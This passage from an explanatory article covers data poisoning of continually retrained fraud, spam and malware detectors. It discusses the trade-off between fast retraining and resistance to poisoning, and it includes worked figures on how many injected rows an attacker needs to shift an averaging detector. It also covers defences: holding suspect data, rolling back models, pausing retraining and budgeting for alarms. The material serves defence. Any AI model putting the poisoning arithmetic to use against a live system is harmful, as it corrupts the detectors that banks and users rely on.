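These worst-case results mean that no regularisation method of this type is guaranteed to distinguish a persistent attack from a real change in the world, though some persistent attacks may still fail.

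Learning in batches also weakens older defences. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes that most of them assume only a small share of the training data is bad. An attacker who poisons one daily batch in 20 corrupts only 5% of the data overall, but that batch may be everything the model learns from that day.

Research on drift and attacks together is still at an early stage. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) describes how well these detectors resist attack as unexplored. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which studies more than a decade of Android apps, also finds too little work on how drift and attacks interact.

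### The retraining dilemma

The faster a model is retrained, the better it keeps up with changes in honest customers' behavior, but the easier it is to poison. McGraw and colleagues rank manipulation of a system that learns during use third among their top ten risks, and describe such attacks as subtle and reasonably easy to carry out.

Averaging over more rows makes Kloft and Laskov's detector harder to manipulate but slower to adapt to legitimate changes in the data. If the average covers n rows, one new row can move it by at most 1/n of the detector's radius. An attacker who controls all the new data and wants to move the average by a tenth of a radius needs 100 rows if n is 1,000, and 1,000 rows if n is 10,000. With the larger n, the detector also needs ten times as many rows to catch up with a legitimate change.

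A detector that averages over all its past data is much harder to move a long way than one that averages over a fixed number of rows. The shift of three radii that needed about 19,000 rows in the earlier example would need only 3,000 if the detector always averaged over 1,000. For short distances the advantage almost disappears. A shift of 0.18 radii, about what the most distant of the 20 web attacks required, takes 197 rows with the full history and 180 with the fixed number. Keeping the full history also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes. After a million old payments, 100,000 payments from customers with new habits move its average only 9% of the way to the new level.

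Throwing away old data doesn't fully remove the influence of old models. Huang and colleagues point out that the current model often helps select or label the data for the next one, so a small error can grow from round to round. But they also note that retraining can be a defence, because it makes a detector harder for attackers to learn about and adapt to.

A poisoned history can also make accurate data look suspicious. Suppose three weeks of false records have raised a bank's estimate of a normal payment from $50 to $80. When the false records stop, the first week of accurate data makes the estimate drop suddenly. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma, because a large update may come from either a bad batch or a good batch that is correcting a bad model. Their solution compares the last two updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them. It works against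 occasional attacks but not against persistent ones, for which they proved that no guarantee exists.

### Acting without a diagnosis

An operator can limit the damage before finding the cause. The first step is to hold the suspect data instead of training on them. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the detector's false-alarm rate. If the rate passes a threshold, the operator stops updating the detector. In their tests, the normal rate was 0.1% and a threshold of 0.5% worked well.

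Many drift detectors already have a stage at which a person could check the new data. Korycki and Krawczyk describe how a first signal makes the system store recent rows and train a replacement model in the background, and a second signal makes it switch to the replacement. A bank could require somebody to check the stored rows before the switch.

The NSA and its partners advise organisations not to store suspicious data when they take in a new dataset. That makes sense for the database a model trains on, but investigators need a separate copy, and the bank will want the data back if it turns out to be genuine.

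The second step is to return to a known good version of the model or file. Yesterday's version is usually good enough after a sudden fault, but it may not be after slow poisoning. If the attack began eight weeks ago, a bank that keeps four weekly copies has no clean one. It helps to keep some much older copies and to test each on a fixed set of cases whose labels people have checked. Restoring an older model doesn't fix live inputs. If the location feed is returning zero, last month's model will also process the zeros as real values, so the bank needs a fallback model that doesn't use distance.

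Third, the operator stops automatic retraining so that bad data, whether from a fault or an attack, doesn't affect the next model. People can then trace where the data came from and when it changed. The agencies recommend a signed record of changes that people can add to but not delete from. If a training database fails its certificate check, they advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database. A valid signature on the vendor's file would suggest that the bank's problem began at the vendor. The operator may not be able to tell an accident from an attack by the values alone, just as the music service couldn't tell a failed join from a real drop in listening.

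If customers have changed, the bank trains the model on the held data. If a feed was faulty, engineers repair it and correct the records where they can. If somebody tampered with the data, the bank discards it, looks for earlier batches from the same source, and brings in the security team. If the cause remains unclear, the bank can pay investigators to label a random sample, which at least shows whether the model is making more mistakes.

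### The cost of harmless alarms

In the illustrative example, 198 of the 200 abrupt changes were accidents, so the bank can't afford an expensive response to each one. Suppose holding the data and checking the release log costs $200, and a full investigation costs $5,000. Fully investigating all 200 changes would cost $1 million a year, or $500,000 per attack. If the bank holds the data and checks the log every time, but fully investigates only the 20 changes the log doesn't explain, it spends $140,000 a year, or $70,000 per attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an attack would cost and how often the response would stop one.

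This calculation leaves out the benefit of a hold in the other 198 cases. A hold keeps the zeros from a broken feed out of the next model whether the cause was an attack or an accident, so the money spent on it isn't wasted if the alarm turns out to be a pipeline fault.

A hold on new data may be wasted if the world has really changed, because the model stays out of date until the hold ends. A day's delay hardly matters for a fraud model whose labels take months to arrive, but the operator of a filter that has to keep up with new spam every hour may be able to accept only a short hold on a small share of the data.

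Screening can reduce accuracy as well. Huang and colleagues describe a spam filter defence that tests each training message and discards it if it causes more mistakes on messages with known labels. The defence rejected every message from one type of attack, but the filter's accuracy on legitimate email fell from 98% to 95%, while its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%. If the messages with known labels are old, such a test may also reject genuine examples of a new habit because they contradict the old pattern.

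An attacker who can set off alarms at will could also use them to keep a bank's retraining switched off until its model is badly out of date. Each hold on data therefore needs a time limit and a named person to decide at the end of it whether to release the data, discard them or pay for more labels.
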